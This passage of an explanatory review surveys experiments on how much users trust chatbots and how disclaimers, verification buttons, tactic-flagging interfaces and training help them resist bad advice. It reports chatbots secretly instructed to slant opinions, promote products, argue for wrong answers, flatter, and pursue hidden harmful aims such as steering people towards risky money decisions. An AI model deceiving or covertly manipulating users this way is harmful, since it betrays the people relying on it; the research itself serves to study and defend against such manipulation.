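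A hidden slant also works better when the user has come to discuss the subject. During the first four weeks of their study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media. For some participants, the chatbot had instructions to present social media positively. This moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of passing remarks on basic income. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained.

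The danger may therefore be greater when users raise the subject themselves. A chatbot that secretly promotes certain mortgages doesn't need to introduce the topic if a user asks which mortgage to take. Similarly, the chatbots that secretly promoted books were talking to customers who already wanted a book. Users may also trust an assistant they have relied on for years far more than these voters trusted one they had used for twelve weeks, but no experiment of this kind has yet lasted long enough to test whether that would affect how easily they are persuaded.

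## Whether trust follows accuracy, and what helps users resist bad advice

A user who has relied on a chatbot for years may be easy to persuade because it has nearly always been right. Her openness is a fault only if she trusts the chatbot more than its reliability warrants. People learn much of what they know by letting better-informed sources change their minds, and a user whom no chatbot could persuade would keep mistakes that one could have corrected.

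### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the chatbot's reliability. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller describe two ways trust can be miscalibrated. Over-trust leads people to rely on an automated system too much, and under-trust leads them to resist using it.

Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 yes-or-no questions and follows its advice 80% of the time, with no idea which answers are good. Otherwise she gives the opposite answer. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, she accepts 72 of its 90 correct answers and rejects 2 of its 10 wrong ones, so she gets 74 questions right. With an assistant that is right 40% of the time, she accepts 32 correct answers and rejects 12 wrong ones, so she gets 44 right. The table shows how she would do if she followed more or less of the advice:

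| Share of advice she follows | Correct answers if the assistant is right 90% of the time | Correct answers if it is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 40 |
| 80% | 74 | 44 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| None | 10 | 60 |

Following 80% of the advice is too little for the good assistant and far too much for the bad one. Distrusting both doesn't solve the problem. If an alarming article leads her to follow only half of the advice from either assistant, she gains 6 correct answers with the bad one and loses 24 with the good one. Outside a yes-or-no quiz, the harm from distrust depends on what she does instead. A user who ignores a correct warning about mixing two medicines and goes by her own guess may be seriously harmed.

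Users do better when they follow good advice more often than bad, a skill called discernment. Researchers can measure it only if participants receive both kinds. If an experiment includes only bad advice, a remedy that makes people doubt everything will look like a success. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for often assessing calibration with overall trust ratings, without evidence of how well the system performs. An average rating of 5 out of 7 could be too high for one chatbot and too low for another.

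### Four experiments with good and bad advisers

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied an adviser's accuracy and measured how many people it persuaded. Most participants were American psychology students. Each answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if it were shrunk to the same size. Students in the first two experiments got 49% right, about what they would get by guessing.

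Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

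The table shows how many people adopted the chatbot's answer to the fifth question:

| Fifth question | Feedback | Chatbot had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant was sure about and had right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
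| One the participant was sure about and had right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference to whether people followed its advice. In the third experiment, the never-right chatbot had more success than the accurate one, 48% to 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the accurate chatbot much more than the inaccurate one. The third experiment assigned feedback at random, and feedback lowered the never-right chatbot's success from 48% to 21%. It did more than make people cautious, because it also raised the accurate chatbot's success from 38% to 67%.

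Even with feedback, people did not adjust enough. In the first experiment, 61% adopted the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong all four times before, though its record was a reason to do the opposite. Those participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They seem to have relied on a chatbot they did not trust, perhaps because they had little idea of the answer and the chatbot at least gave reasons.

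The 67% figure is only partly reassuring, because the chatbot's fifth answer in that experiment was always wrong. Two-thirds of the people whose chatbot had a perfect record until then gave up a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of, on average. Their trust misled them, but it was reasonable, because feedback had just shown them that two of their own four confident answers were wrong and all four of the chatbot's were right.

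Judging a chatbot by its record therefore protects users better from an incompetent chatbot than from one that is accurate until its operator has something to gain. Participants also did not work out why the bad chatbot was wrong. In the first experiment, it had been instructed to mislead them, but they thought honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) were about as likely as such instructions (5.9). The distinction matters because an assistant that makes mistakes about tax may still be useful for recipes, while one instructed to deceive could do so on any subject.

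Jones and colleagues also come close to the experiment needed to test whether trust makes people easier to persuade. They randomly assigned the chatbot's record before the final attempt, and people who had seen it succeed were easier to persuade than people who had seen it fail. This supports an effect of trust in the chatbot's competence more strongly than the correlations in the flood experiment do, but it isn't proof. The researchers asked about trust only at the end. The chatbot also wrote its arguments freely and could see the earlier conversations, so it may have argued less well with people who had learned to doubt it.

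Most of the effect seems to come from users losing trust, since new users apparently start with most of the trust they will ever give a chatbot. The accurate chatbot was already very persuasive in the first conversation, before it had a track record, so it had little room to improve. In the one experiment designed to test for an increase, the preregistered comparison showed none, but a fairer comparison made afterwards suggested a modest rise, from 74% to 90%.

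People who received no feedback could still partly distinguish the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Yet those who had resisted its false claims were no more resistant on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to blame the chatbot until someone confirmed the mistake.

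Participants in the experiments earned nothing for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. People might check more carefully when a wrong answer would cost them money. Over months of use, they might also learn more, or forget the mistakes they noticed.

### Human advisers and bare hints

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. The adviser had been right on either all four earlier questions or half of them. Over the whole session, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which they and the adviser had agreed from the start. When the adviser disagreed on the first question, people switched to the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time.

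This does not show that people trust machines more than they trust each other. The researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor", and participants with a human adviser were about as likely to think it was an AI as a person. Their guess had no clear effect on whether they followed the advice. The chatbot's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it explained correct answers better. When arguing for the correct answer, human advisers made a false statement in 35% of conversations (one said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity"), compared with 4.8% for the chatbot.

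A good record helped human advisers much less than it helped the chatbot. On the fifth question, the chatbot succeeded 55% of the time after a half-right record and 90% after a perfect one, while the human advisers' success rose only from 45% to 51%. Participants noticed that the accurate human advisers had made few mistakes but did not rate them as more reliable. This may also be because the human advisers explained their answers poorly, since someone who gives a silly reason for a right answer may seem lucky.

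A chatbot can benefit from a record of accuracy even without conversation. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer and gave no reasons. Hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. But with feedback, hints from an accurate source persuaded 25%, and hints from an inaccurate one persuaded 6%. On the main measure, the effect of the record was at least as clear for hints as for conversations. People may have learned that the source's answers tend to be right without forming anything like a relationship with it.

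### Flattery, and who resisted best

Jones and colleagues searched the conversations for tactics associated with successful persuasion and found the most consistent link with flattery. When the chatbot disagreed with someone, flattery in its first message was associated with about 2.5 times the odds of persuading them, after adjustment for features of the person's opening message, such as whether it expressed disagreement.

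The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so the chatbot may have flattered people who already sounded friendly or undecided. Still, the result fits Sun and Wang's experiment, in which compliments made a chatbot seem more sincere only if it kept presenting both sides. Praise may be easier to believe from someone who disagrees. But flattery is not essential to persuasion. GPT-5 was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

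Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability got more of those questions right, but were no harder to talk out of their answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. Each standard deviation increase in the trait was associated with about 4 percentage points less persuasion.

Being sure of a correct answer helped more. The researchers' model predicts that a chatbot arguing for a falsehood would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the correct answer, compared with 60% of those who were 90% sure. People who were sure of a wrong answer gave it up almost as readily as people who were unsure, which suggests that confident people had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Still, holding on to every answer they feel sure about would serve users poorly, because 45% of the answers that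 participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Disclaimers

The easiest remedy is a warning that the chatbot may be wrong. In an early study, Bickmore (2021) tested spoken disclaimers on 32 people who asked a voice assistant for medical advice, and found that a disclaimer made them more likely to say they would consult a doctor before acting. That is a sensible response to medical advice of unknown quality, but the result concerns only what people said they would do, and it doesn't show that they could tell good answers from bad ones.

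Later evidence is less encouraging. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about finance, health and AI. The passages had a disclaimer in small type, in bold or in a banner, or no disclaimer. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5, and the position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it.

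That reaction is understandable, since people who admit their limits are often more honest. But this is a small exploratory study by a school student, and its main measure is odd. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence 3.12 out of 5 for passages without one, and 3.26 for passages with a banner.

Larger experiments had similar results. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning that AI may be biased made no detectable difference to persuasion, and the "Sponsored" label in the book experiment had at most a small effect. In their second experiment, Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. About nine in ten still adopted the answer of a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. Everyone read this instruction, so its effect can't be isolated. It may have made people more sceptical, but evidently not enough.

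A fixed disclaimer is unlikely to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears under every answer. At best, it lowers trust in all of them equally. Hedges that appear only on wrong answers do better, as the experiment on referential uncertainty showed, but a developer can place them correctly only if the system can detect its own errors.

### Tools for checking an answer

Checking an answer could improve discernment because it gives the user information about that particular answer. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people, whom they told were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant sent the assistant one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

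People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines work mechanically and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. On this account, a conversational style increases trust mainly by removing a reason to doubt the chatbot. The finding contrasts with the experiment in six countries, where human-like design did not raise trust overall. The tasks differed, and a chatbot's manner may do more to reassure people when it gives health advice.

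The researchers also varied how easily people could check the reply. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Others had to click a button to check the information before continuing, could choose to click it, or had no such option. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those with a choice used the button. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone was not enough to lower it.

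The result for the optional button partly reflects who chose to click it. People who already doubted the ginger claim had more reason to check it, so they might have trusted the assistant less even without the button. The compulsory version avoids this problem because everyone had to click. But it would be tiresome in daily use, and people who must click a button many times a day may stop reading what it shows them.

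Every answer in the experiment was false, so lower trust was always the right response. The button may have helped people recognise false claims, or checking may have made them suspicious of anything the assistant said. To distinguish between these explanations, Liao and Sundar would have needed to include some true answers and see whether people still believed them after checking.

A voluntary tool also helps only those who use it. If, hypothetically, checking a false answer halved the chance of believing it, and half of users checked, belief in false answers would fall by only a quarter overall. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, report that some users always check a chatbot's answers, others never do, and people still rely on chatbots when they have fact-checking tools. A better fact-checking tool may therefore mostly benefit people who were already careful.

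The same study found that a warm manner made people agree more with incorrect answers. The flood experiment, by the same researchers, found no such effect of warmth, but there the chatbot argued a case with no right or wrong answer. The study with incorrect answers also found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate. If that link is causal, asking a second chatbot may be a practical check, though two chatbots trained on similar text can make the same mistake.

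### Exposing the chatbot's tactics

Checking facts is little help against a chatbot that misleads people with flattery or a false sense of urgency. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that points out such tactics during the conversation. In their experiment, 488 Americans sought advice from a chatbot with a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people towards high-risk decisions when they asked about managing money. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with an explanation of how it might influence them and what the chatbot stood to gain.

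The interface reduced people's average movement towards the belief the chatbot was promoting from 15.3 points out of 100 to 3.3, a reduction of 78%. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning achieved a 28% reduction, though the experiments differ in many ways. Like a general warning, the interface gives people a reason to doubt the chatbot, but it also shows them what in particular to doubt.

The interface lowered users' opinions of the chatbot's motives more than of its ability. Ratings of its good intentions fell from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7, or 0.84 standard deviations, while ratings of its capability fell by 0.52 standard deviations. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, the interface mainly reduced trust in benevolence and integrity, which earlier warnings about bias and hidden motives also seemed to target. But most users did not confront the chatbot. They challenged its motives in only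 4.6% of their messages and the substance of its claims in 28.4%, and in 40.5% they carried on without resisting.

Smith and colleagues tested the interface only with a manipulative chatbot, so whether it helped users tell good advice from bad is unknown. Someone who reads that a chatbot could be manipulative might reject honest advice just as firmly. The study found a small sign of this effect. Both groups trusted AI assistants in general less afterward, and the belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had used the interface. The study did not test whether these people would also follow an honest assistant's advice less.

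The tags also came from the manipulative chatbot's own plans, which real users would not see. The chatbot had to plan its tactic before each reply, and the interface displayed the plan. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human judges barely more than chance would predict, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Such an unreliable detector would tag many honest replies and miss many manipulative ones. The experiment therefore shows how much accurate tags could help, but not how to provide them when an operator wants to hide its aims.

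### Training users

Training users would work with any chatbot, including one whose operator refuses to cooperate. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave 274 Americans one of two short lessons. One group spent about 15 minutes playing a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers and chose the replies that a reward system scored higher. They also saw how a model can use emotional appeals or personal details to persuade. The other group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

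Participants then talked to one of three persuasive chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, another tried to extract money for no stated purpose, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants did not spend any real money.

The role-playing lesson lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%, which is a smaller drop in the share of people persuaded. For example, 32.4% of the group that watched the video paid the chatbot that asked for money without a purpose, and 42% lower odds would bring that share to about 22%. The evidence for the overall effect is modest (p = 0.045), and the study was too small to show much about each chatbot separately.

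Trust does not seem to explain the effect. It fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 after each lesson, and trust after the lesson did not predict who was persuaded (a coefficient of 0.04). Self-rated knowledge of AI rose more after the role-playing lesson but did not predict persuasion either. Participants may have learned to recognise particular tactics, which a question about trust in AI would not measure. In the flood experiment, people who reported more familiarity with AI tended to rely on the assistant more, which is another reason to doubt that familiarity alone protects people.

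Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson produced general resistance, because persuasion fell for both the charity and the chatbot with no good cause. They also see signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the role-playing lesson gave more to the charity (an average of $71.81, compared with $62.54) and less to the other chatbot ($43.18, compared with $60.82). But the lesson had also changed which people agreed to pay. If it put off half-hearted donors, the average gift would rise even if nobody had become more generous.

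Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, at 6.17 out of 7 compared with 5.31. It is hard to count this as discernment, because the chatbot favoured certain hotels and often used one-sided information and claims of scarcity. A discerning customer might have rated it lower. On balance, the lesson made people harder to persuade, but there is little evidence that it made them better at choosing when to be persuaded.

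The evidence for training people about voice assistants is weaker. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tested two online lessons of about 25 minutes each, on 36 and 34 students. One lesson explained why people treat machines as human and the risks of doing so. The other taught students to recognise persuasive design and gave them strategies for resisting it. Students' trust in how the assistants handle private information fell after both lessons, by 0.33 and 0.43 points on a five-point scale.

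Neither study had a control group, so students may have given lower ratings the second time because they could see what the lesson was for. Neither study tested whether students became harder to persuade. Students who took the lesson on human-likeness became less confident that they could avoid an assistant's influence (from 3.42 to 3.00). Those who took the lesson on strategies became more confident that they could recognise it (from 3.00 to 3.44) but no more confident that they could resist it. The results show a general drop in trust in voice assistants, but not whether students got better at telling good advice from bad.

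Both training programmes taught people about AI systems in general, whereas the feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments taught them about the particular assistant they were using. Users can create some of that feedback themselves. For example, a landlord who wants help with tenancy law could first ask the assistant ten questions that his solicitor has already answered, then count the mistakes. The questions would have to be as hard as the ones he plans to ask later, since an assistant that gives the correct notice period for an ordinary lease may still be wrong about an unusual one.
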